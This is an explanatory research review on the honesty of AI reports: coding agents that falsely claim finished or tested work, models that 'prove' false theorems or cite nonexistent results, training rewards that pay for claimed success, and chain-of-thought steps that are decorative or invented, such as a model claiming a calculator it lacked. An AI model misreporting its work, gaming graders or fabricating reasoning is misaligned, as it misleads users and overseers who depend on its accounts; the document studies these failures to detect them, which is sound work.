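In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the longer job of building or improving another agent to meet a customer's written requirements. Five models each attempted 25 tasks. The models could test their work on a few visible examples, and the researchers then scored the finished agents on hidden ones. On the ten tasks that required a complete new agent, the best model averaged 19.1 out of 100.

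The researchers audited the final reports for the tasks of building a new agent and optimizing an existing one. They counted a report as unsupported only if the model's own actions, files or feedback contradicted it. Failure on the hidden examples was not enough by itself, since the model had never seen them.

| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
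| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random across the 61 reports, the chance that all nine would fall among the 40 claiming completion would be about 1.6%. Part of this pattern is expected, because an agent that admits failure makes fewer claims that the record could contradict. The pattern is still useful to users, because more than one in five claims of completion in this sample were false.

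In four of the nine reports, the model vouched for code whose final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both visible examples, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations working. One round earlier, a judge had given the agent 5 points out of 100 on both examples and told Qwen3.6 that no citations matched.

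The overall rate in the *AgentSWE* audit was nine in 61, or about 15%. This is not comparable with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, because they also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, while the audit required a contradiction. Their sample also covered different tasks and included developers who gave instructions along the way.

The agents that the models delivered also made false reports. On the tasks that added features to existing products, 13 of the 33 delivered versions reported outcomes that their logs or stored data contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change to the user's files exactly once, when it had not applied the change.

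### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI reports two tests of this behavior in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. One measures how often a model's final response to a coding task misrepresents its work, for instance by falsely claiming that it completed an action, had access to a tool, ran a check, or still has work running in the background. At the highest reasoning effort, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In the other test, a model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

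OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match those in ordinary use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behavior. The ratios suggest Astra is better than Sol under these conditions, but users can't infer from them how many of Astra's reports are false. OpenAI later updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so these ratios should not be combined with the newer results.

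In the search test, a model fails if it answers from memory without mentioning that the search tool is missing, even if its answer is right and it never claims to have searched. Such an answer may still mislead a user who asked for current information.

### Why agents make false reports

None of these studies isolates a cause. One possible explanation is that training rewards models for appearing to finish a task. If the reward on a coding task depends only on whether the code is correct, a false statement in the model's report of its work does not lower the reward. If another language model grades the work partly by reading the report, a false statement may even raise the score.

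Suppose an agent has done half of a task and would get 0.5 points for reporting that honestly. If the agent claims it finished, the grader gives it one point, or zero if the grader inspects the log. If the grader inspects 30% of reports, a false claim scores 0.7 points on average. An honest report would score higher on average only if the grader inspected more than half of reports.

Some evidence suggests that graders can be misled in this way. Yang and colleagues cite work by Advani on language-model judges that rely on superficial signs of completion, such as a confident closing statement. They also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores for them but not their accuracy. GPT-4 was harder to mislead in one test, where a fixed, persuasive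 reply with nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

These findings make the explanation plausible, but they come from experiments on judges and simulators. Tang and colleagues, whose labels Yang and colleagues started from, hypothesize that such rewards cause coding agents to overstate their work. Testing this would require training otherwise identical agents with and without a penalty for false reports.

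An agent may also have lost the information it needs. Transluce suggested this explanation for o3, because OpenAI's system discarded the model's chain of thought after each turn. If a user then asked how it had found an answer, the model had no record of its reasoning and could only construct a plausible account. Agents sometimes discard evidence themselves. In one SWE-chat case, an agent filtered a code checker's output so that it saw only a summary line with the number of files checked, then reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error.

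In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.5 described improvements from its fourth round of work, but the researchers evaluated the product from its third. The test program had chosen the third round because it scored highest on the visible examples. The model may simply have described its latest work. Lost information is a less convincing explanation for Qwen3.6's report, because that model had received feedback that contradicted it one round earlier in the same session.

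Many false claims look like ordinary mistakes. The agent that counted 14 pending tasks gained nothing from the error, and the agent whose code returned too early had probably overlooked a bug. Human programmers also announce fixes that don't work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made itself look worse by reporting that a task had scored zero in every round, when the record showed scores of 36 and 22. But in the same report it left out four tasks on which its chosen version had become worse.

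*AgentSWE* found no contradiction in the reports that admitted failure. If errors were purely random, we would expect agents to report finished work as unfinished about as often as the reverse, so this finding suggests a bias towards claiming success. However, the numbers are small, and the bias could come from training text in which people mostly announce completed work.

### When is a false report deception?

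The coding test that OpenAI calls a test of deception measures misleading statements, not what the model believed. Yang and colleagues call a report "unfaithful" when it does not match the log, regardless of intent, so the term covers both an agent that overlooked a bug and one that invented a test.

Under the definition of honesty used here, an agent's statement is dishonest if it contradicts a record available to the agent, as Qwen3.6's claim that all citations worked did. An assurance that goes beyond what a limited test showed, such as the one about the plugin, is an unverified claim. Calling it dishonest would require evidence that the agent doubted it.

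Deception is a stronger charge, because under Ren and colleagues' definition a lie must contradict what the model believes. An Anthropic Alignment Science Blog post on honesty and lie detection similarly describes models that generate "statements they believe to be false". By that standard, calling a report deceptive requires evidence that the model internally represented the truth when it wrote the report. A chain of thought that includes the fact that the tests were never run, followed by a report that they passed, would be strong evidence.

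An agent's later admission is much weaker evidence that it knew its first report was false. All the cases behind Yang and colleagues' four categories include an admission, but the agent often made it only after re-examining its work. The agent in the database case found the fault in its setup routine only when the user challenged it, so it may have believed what it first reported.

Researchers could settle some of these cases by adapting the method of the *MASK* benchmark. They would leave the log in the agent's context and ask the agent several times, in neutral words, whether it had run the tests. If it consistently answered no after reporting that they had passed, its report would contradict its belief as *MASK* measures it. If it answered yes, the report would still be false, but the agent would more likely have misread its log. In either case, a developer would need to check the log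 before accepting the code.

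## What is a model's claim to have proved something worth?

A proof is harder to check than a coding agent's report, which a developer can compare with the agent's log, or the numerical answer to a competition problem, which a program can check immediately. A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion in advance, so a grader has only the argument to assess, and one false step can invalidate the whole argument.

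A reward based only on the final answer never tests the argument, and many theorems have no final number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained with such rewards often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires full proofs. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, and each model attempted each problem four times, producing 264 solutions. Two judges independently graded each solution out of 7 points, with partial credit. All the judges had been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one.

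The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8.0 and 10.3, and the other seven models scored 2.0 or less. Those seven produced 168 solutions, and one of them earned full marks.

The models nevertheless almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues note two exceptions, both by o3, which conceded on problem 2 that it could not produce a rigorous solution. They add that human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded. A claim of proof from one of the seven weakest models was almost no evidence that the proof worked, because the model made the claim whether or not it did.

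The judges recorded the first faulty step in each failed solution, and flawed logic was the most common kind of error. In one case, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then asserted it for all of them. o3-mini often called crucial steps "trivial" and skipped them. Several models checked small cases and assumed the pattern continued. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited plausible theorems that the judges could not find anywhere, and it did so in all four of its attempts at problem 6.

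In another solution, the reasoning model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but put only 2 in a box as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that bases the reward on a boxed answer.

Models were also poor judges of these proofs. Even with the grading scheme and a correct solution to refer to, o3-mini gave QwQ's solutions an average of 23.8 points, while the human judges gave them 1.2.

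The scores soon went out of date. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think matched its score of 35 out of 42. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. In an interview with two of the model's developers, Scientific American presented this lack of an answer as a major step toward solving hallucination.

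The evidence that newer models are more likely to admit failure is thin. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* mentions a Stanford professor who documented newer OpenAI models admitting that they couldn't solve a mathematical problem. The article names neither the professor nor the problem, and gives no indication of how often the models did this.

### Proofs of false statements

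Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested whether models would claim to prove false statements. They took problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini use the solutions to write false but plausible versions, which an IMO medalist then refined or discarded. One original problem is to find the difference between the largest and smallest areas of a hexagon drawn through six given points. The altered version is to show that the difference is 40, which is wrong.

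The benchmark has 504 such problems. A reply fails if it presents a proof of the false statement. It passes if it identifies the statement as false, or restores the original statement and solves that instead. GPT-5-mini grades each reply by majority vote over three calls, and its verdicts matched human labels 95% of the time. These are the results for four of the ten models.

| Model | "Proved" the false statement | Solved the original problem |
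|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved almost the same share of the original problems, but DeepSeek claimed nearly twice as many false proofs. Mathematical ability therefore does not fully explain the failures. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original problem and 21.5% when it had solved it. A small model decided which originals counted as solved, so this division is approximate.

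Telling models to check the statement first lowered DeepSeek's rate by 34 percentage points, but the improvement came mainly from replies in which the model solved the intended problem without pointing out the change. The benchmark counts these replies as successes, but a user who overlooks the change may still believe the original statement is true.

Stated confidence did little to filter out false proofs. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 replies from each of two Qwen models and kept the most or least confident one, which reduced the rate of false proofs by at most 6.4 points. Fine-tuning the smaller model on replies that rejected false statements lowered its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

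The rates rose by up to 15.6 points when the researchers made the model appear to have proposed the false theorem itself, which is a concern for agents that work on their own conjectures. All ten models date from 2025, so their failure rates may not apply to current ones.

### Rewarding a candid assessment

DeepSeekMath-V2, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, was trained to write and grade proofs. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its errors and gives it a score. Experts had scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

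Under this reward, a verifier can get full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while listing errors that don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It rates whether the listed errors are real and justify the score, and the researchers multiply the verifier's reward by that rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself gave those ratings, and the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before.

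The model that wrote the proofs had a similar fault. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded both parts of the reply:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives its own proof, and m is a rating of how well the model's self-assessment is justified. A reply in the wrong format receives no reward.

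| Proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Complete and rigorous, well justified | 1 |
| Sound | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, with the real errors named | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, but with invented errors | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete and rigorous | 0 |

A model that has failed to find a proof gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success. It has no incentive to fail on purpose, because a sound proof gets a higher reward than an honest admission of failure, even when the model wrongly says it has failed.

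But the reward trains the model to give a verdict rather than a probability. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being sound and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. Calling it complete earns 0.60 on average, scoring it 0.5 earns 0.576, and calling it fatally flawed earns at most 0.552. The model therefore does best by claiming full success for any proof it thinks is more likely sound than not. As with DCPO, this happens because the penalty is based on absolute distance.

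The score s also comes from the verifier, so any kind of error it misses goes unpenalized. To keep improving the verifier, the researchers needed labels for increasingly hard proofs. They generated many analyses of each proof, used meta-verification to confirm or reject the reported errors, and labeled a proof as sound only if no error was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments when checked, but they give no figure.

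For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified real errors in its own proofs. This contrasts sharply with the USA Olympiad test, but the model left only four problems not fully solved across the three contests reported.

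### Research problems and withheld answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own research as a challenge called First Proof. They had solved the problems but not published the solutions. *First Proof* (2026) reports that they first tried the problems on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The prompts stated that each question had an answer and asked for a best effort at a rigorous and complete one, without mentioning the option of admitting failure.

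OpenAI ran an internal model and published attempts at all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judges at least five likely to be correct (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). It had thought the same of the attempt at problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Several other attempts were still under review.

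OpenAI says its staff suggested retrying promising strategies, asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts at some problems. The company's estimate of five likely successes therefore reflects human judgment as well as the model's, and the reversal on problem 2 shows that people can misjudge such proofs too.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent that *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes as a loop of a generator, a verifier and a reviser. It solved six of the ten problems, according to a majority of the assessors. The score would be the same whether an agent gave no answer to the other four or claimed false proofs for them. Giving no answer is far more useful to a mathematician who has to read the output.

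*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares a valid proof produced by Aletheia, labeled 7B, with another, 7A, that contained a well-hidden fatal error. The researchers shortened 7A, added a missing condition and ran it ten times through an agent that checks each step. The agent rejected the proof nine times. In the other run, it marked the faulty step as valid at the start without checking it carefully.

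The organizers tested a second batch of ten problems themselves in late May and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with three university-built systems that call public models. At least two experts refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On one problem, no system made substantial progress.

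The referees' complaints resembled those about the olympiad proofs a year earlier. The systems tended to work out routine parts in great detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes asserting that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". They also cited papers that did not contain the claimed results, although the university systems tried to check their citations. A reader therefore can't judge a proof by how careful most of it looks.

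A passing solution could also contain false or unverified claims about what other papers prove. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to ask for no more than minor revisions if the mathematics was correct and comprehensible, however bad the citations were.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reader's judgment of each step by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were. If the kernel accepts the file, the theorem stated in it holds, unless the kernel is faulty or the proof uses an unsuitable added axiom.

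Lean also lets authors leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. When OpenAI published ten results by its Astra model in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files contained no such gaps.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the author claims in words. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who wants to prove that one quantity is never smaller than another might write that their difference is at least zero. With natural numbers, Lean would accept a proof of that statement for any two quantities, so the proof would not establish the intended claim. A definition with contradictory conditions causes a similar problem, because anything follows from a contradiction.

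A person therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, written by a mathematician, says that a reader of a Lean proof needs to understand only the technical terms in the theorem. That may take minutes for a statement about whole numbers, but it is much harder for a theorem about fluids or quantum systems whose definitions the model also wrote. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company's post about the August release, also stresses that someone must check whether the formal question is the intended one.

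The worth of a model's claimed proof came into dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof runs to about 230,000 lines. According to Liu, critics questioned whether its formal statement matched the informal one. Liu cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who state in their title that checking a model's own formalization in Lean does not guarantee a correct proof in natural language. The result does not settle the famous version of the problem, which has no outside force.

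On 20 November 2026, the mathematician L. Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released a short note and a Lean formalization that reportedly runs to 17 million lines. Nobody can read a proof that long, so confidence in it depends on Lean's kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. The same day, Alpöge and T. Buckmaster posted a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes that they had not released its numerical part and that nobody had independently checked the proof, so the Lean files alone did not settle the question.

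A formal proof can also be correct without explaining much. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Another mathematician ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and the author then used ChatGPT to turn the result into a readable argument. The Lean check covers only the formal proof, so the readable version could contain mistakes.

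### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of which evidently led to nothing that OpenAI chose to publish. It is unclear whether the model admitted failure on those problems or a later filter removed its false proofs. The company disclosed less in August, when, as Willison (2026) pointed out, it did not say how many problems it had tried without success.

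According to Liu, about half of the manuscripts, or some 360, were still unverified when OpenAI released them.

Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but the share with errors could be higher, since experts can't examine hundreds of research papers in a few days.

Liu and collaborators ran their verification program, OSVerify, on eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. One agent in OSVerify proposes possible errors in each part of a proof, and another decides whether they are real and how serious they are. The program found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. This shows that a published proof can be wrong even when its main theorem is right.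 It does not give an error rate for the other manuscripts, because Liu helped build the tool and the eleven preprints were not a random sample.

Repeated checking by ordinary models can miss such errors. In another case, Liu and two coauthors used AI to prove a conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the paper.

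OSVerify also misses errors. Its developers tested it with the fairly weak model gpt-oss-120b on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them invalid. When allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, it caught 58.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 35.9% for a vote among 16 ordinary reviews. A single review could meet that limit only by accepting every proof.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how likely a passing proof is to be valid. The checker passes 42% of invalid proofs. If it also passes 95% of valid ones, and half of the submitted proofs are valid, a passing proof has a 69% chance of being valid. If only one submission in ten is valid, the chance falls to 20%. A stronger model would probably do better, but the chance would still depend on what share of the submitted proofs are invalid, so an agent that withholds its failed attempts makes the proofs it does submit more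 credible.

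## Why are fabricated reasoning steps hard to detect?

Proof verifiers look for steps that are wrong or that don't follow from earlier ones. But a chain of thought can misrepresent how the model reached its answer even if every line is true. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. The working could contain any of these bad steps.

| Kind of step | Example | Evidence needed to identify it |
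|---|---|---|
| False step | "17 × 24 = 398" | A correct calculation |
| Decorative step | "Check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17", when the model would answer 408 whatever this line said | A test in which someone alters the step and the answer stays the same |
| Invented justification | The user suggests 418, and the model writes "340 + 78 = 418" to get there | Signs that the answer produced the step, for instance that a different suggestion leads to different working |
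| Report of something that never happened | "I ran this in Python and got 408", from a model without Python | A log of the model's tools or, for arithmetic in its head, evidence from its activations |

A reader who has only the text can identify the false step but not the others. A step can also belong to several rows. For example, the 78 in "340 + 78" should be 68, so that step is both false and invented to fit. The claim about Python is untrue even though 408 is right.

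Invented justifications and reports of things that never happened both count as fabricated steps here, because they report an inference or calculation that did not take place. A decorative step is not necessarily fabricated, because the model may have checked its answer, found nothing wrong and left it unchanged.

### A cosine that the model did not compute

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced which features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to what it wrote. Features are patterns of activation that stand for recognizable concepts. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the model working out the square root of 64 on the way. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers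 found no sign of any calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing.

Anyone can check the value, which is about 0.755 if the number is in radians, but the claim about the calculator would have been false even if the guess had been correct.

The researchers then told the model that someone had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The next step in the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 and division, the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different final answer, the model's working led to that answer instead. On the square-root problem, it kept getting 8 whatever they suggested. These interventions are strong evidence that the model derived the cosine from the suggested answer, although the cosine comes first in the text.

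Showing that no calculation took place is harder. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so the researchers could have missed a calculation. The model may also have guessed slightly better than chance, since the cosine of an unknown number is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0. A claim to have used a calculator is easier to disprove, because it is enough to know that the model had no tools. Ran and colleagues relied on the same fact when they confirmed that ten program runs were invented.

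The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, so the example shows that fabrication happens but not how often. They need a few hours to interpret the result even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a reasoning model's chain of thought can be thousands of words long.

A model can also do a real calculation and describe it wrongly. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates the sum roughly along one path and works out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it describes the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The explanation is inaccurate, but it is dishonest only if the model has some record of its real method.

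### Altering a step to see if the answer changes

Altering steps and measuring the effect requires less access to a model's internals, and researchers can do it for every step in a chain. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat each sentence as a step. They cut the chain after each one, add the words "The final result is", and read the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with the full chain. They then repeat this after changing each number in the step by 1, 2 or 3, or after deleting the step if it has no numbers.

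They run this comparison twice, once with the earlier working intact and once with its numbers altered too. The True-Thinking Score, or TTS, averages the two effects:

TTS = ½ × ( |P(s, C) − P(s′, C)| + |P(s, C′) − P(s′, C′)| )

Here s is the step, C is the working before it, and s′ and C′ are the altered versions. P is the probability of the model's original answer.

The second comparison matters most for steps that check earlier work. For example, the working may have already reached 408 before a step confirms it by another method. These hypothetical probabilities of answering 408 show what might happen if the model uses the check.

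| Earlier working | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The check hardly matters when the earlier working is intact, because the model already has its answer, but when that working contains errors, a valid check can still lead it to the right answer. The TTS is 0.26. If the model ignored the check, both differences would be close to zero.

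Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one chain, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute the value more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of the recalculation scored below 0.005.

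These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning has no effect on the answer, because the test measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately afterwards. Early in a long calculation, a model may assign almost no probability to its eventual answer whether or not the latest step is altered. The step then scores near zero, even if every later line depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect if this happens often. They acknowledge that the method is approximate and may miss some of a step's effects on the answer.

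Their experiment with shortened chains only partly answers this concern. When they deleted the half of the steps with the lowest scores and asked again for the answer, accuracy stayed nearly as high, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But later lines carry earlier results forward. If a chain contains "17 × 24 = 408" and then "408 + 92 = 500", the first line is no longer needed once the second exists, although the model may have needed it to write the second. (They also report that training on shortened chains reduced the length of a model's reasoning by 66%. Their own token counts on MATH, 732 before and 488 after, show a reduction of one third.)

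A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence that models fail to use some of their own correct checks. They compared activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and took the average difference as a direction in activation space. They then collected cases where the earlier working contained errors, the model's own check was correct, and the model still gave the wrong answer. Shifting the activations for the check along this direction corrected up to 51% of the answers. This suggests that the model could often use the correct check but did not do so by default.

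Pushing activations along the direction also made models rely on steps they would otherwise have ignored. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter distilled model had answered MATH problems correctly despite an altered step. Pushing that step's activations along the direction made 49.8% of the answers wrong, compared with 2.0% for a random push of the same size. The reverse push was meant to make the model disregard an altered step that had misled it. It corrected 69.2% of answers, but a random push corrected 30.2%, so this effect is less specific to the direction.

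### Following the answer's probability

Another approach is to leave the chain intact and look for the point at which the model settles on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this to nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, they passed the network's activations through its output layer to get the probability of the right answer, and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. They then checked whether the text had stated the answer by that step. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

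Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the mismatches as confabulated steps, in which the text and the measured commitment disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. In one chain, the probability of the right answer was above 0.8 from the first step, but the model continued for more than 30 steps, including some presented as checks. Li and colleagues use "confabulated" as a label for this pattern and don't claim that such steps never play a role.

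A genuine check of a right answer can also change nothing, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total. Li and colleagues respond to this objection with an analysis of 1,704 confabulated steps from 314 chains. The model's preferred answer stayed the same through all of them, and in 90.1% of the steps the probability moved by less than 0.001. They argue that if these steps were real checks, at least a few would have led the model to revise its answer.

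But the way the steps were selected nearly guarantees this stability. A check that overturned the answer would usually have moved the probability by far more than 0.02, so the step would not have been among the 1,704. The average probability at these steps was 0.85. Even if it fell by the maximum of 0.02 each time, it would take 28 steps in a row to reach the 0.3 threshold, and the chains contained an average of only 5.4 confabulated steps. The guarantee isn't complete because other steps can lie between the selected ones, and a tiny change could reverse two nearly tied answers. Still, the stability follows mostly from the definition, so it can't be used to distinguish an empty check from a successful one.

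The same selection leaves out checks that correct mistakes. Li and colleagues track the probability of the right answer, which jumps when a model catches its own error, so the step falls into a different category. To test whether a check is real, researchers have to insert an error that the check should catch, as Zhao and colleagues do by altering the earlier reasoning.

The 58% also doesn't measure how often models keep writing after they have decided, because the definition doesn't require a high probability. A step also counts as confabulated if the text has stated the answer while the measured probability stays near zero. On MMLU-Pro, the text tended to state the answer before the measured probability rose. All 5,880 mismatches from Gemma 3 27B counted as confabulated because that model compresses its output probabilities. Without that model, the share is still 56.5%, but the other models'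 figures can also include such steps.

Sometimes the measured probability also lags behind the text. In one MATH problem, after a model had derived that an expression was at least 16, the probability of the answer 16 was still 0.00. It rose to 1.00 only at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was 16. The method apparently measured how likely the model was to write the answer at that point, rather than whether the working had established it.

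In 1,733 reasoning chains, Li and colleagues replaced the text of a confabulated step with text of the same length from another chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. The 0.2-point drop is indistinguishable from no change, so the model evidently didn't need the wording of the confabulated steps to give its answer. But replacing a real check that had confirmed the answer would have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't distinguish fabricated checks from real ones.

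They also cut chains off at a confabulated step and asked the model for its answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. However, they always chose the confabulated step where the right answer was most probable, while a random cut could come before the model had worked anything out. The gain was 2.8 points overall when compared with a cut one or two steps away. It was 8.0 points on a set of logical deduction problems and close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, which require more calculation or scientific reasoning.

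The study also contains evidence that written checks can affect answers, for better or worse. When the researchers added an instruction to verify each step, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 40 logical deduction problems rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on another logic test fell from 87.5% to 65.0%.

### Why readers and judges miss these steps

Most people who read a chain of thought can't rerun the model or inspect its activations, so they have only the text to judge by. A model trained on millions of worked solutions can write "let me verify this" in the right place whether or not it then verifies anything. The octagon recalculation contained correct arithmetic and a sensible reason for doing it, so nothing in the text looked suspicious.

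Rewards based only on whether the final answer is correct don't detect fabricated reasoning steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) traces this kind of training back to STaR, a 2022 method that trained a model on its own reasoning chains that had reached correct answers. If one of those chains contains a fabricated step, training can make similar steps more likely.

A language model that judges the reasoning could in principle do better. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave judges worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked whether the answer followed. Madiraju left some solutions intact, deleted a required step from some, and added a plausible but invented fact to others. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge accepted.

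| Judge | Intact | Required step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.7% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 98.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% |

The judges accepted between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step, but this alone doesn't show that they accepted invalid reasoning. Madiraju points out that they had to say whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, and that they could often infer the missing step from the rest. For example, if a solution says that there are 12 boxes of 8 pens and then that 96 pens cost $192 at $2 each, a reader can work out that 12 × 8 = 96 and reasonably accept the result.

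A judge that fills in a gap in a solution can't tell whether the model did that part of the work, and it gives the solution credit for reasoning that the judge supplied. This matters a great deal if the judge's task is to find out what the model worked out or checked, though it matters little if the user wants only a correct total.

Gemma-4-26B was noticeably better at spotting invented facts, though it still accepted about seven in ten of those solutions. Madiraju suggests that an inserted claim is visible in one place, while a judge must reconstruct the intended argument to notice a missing step. The other results are less informative. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, answered "valid" to 148 of 150 solutions with a deleted step, so it was hardly judging. None of the judges is a frontier model, and the study includes no solutions with plain arithmetic errors, which would have shown whether the smaller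 judges could reject anything.

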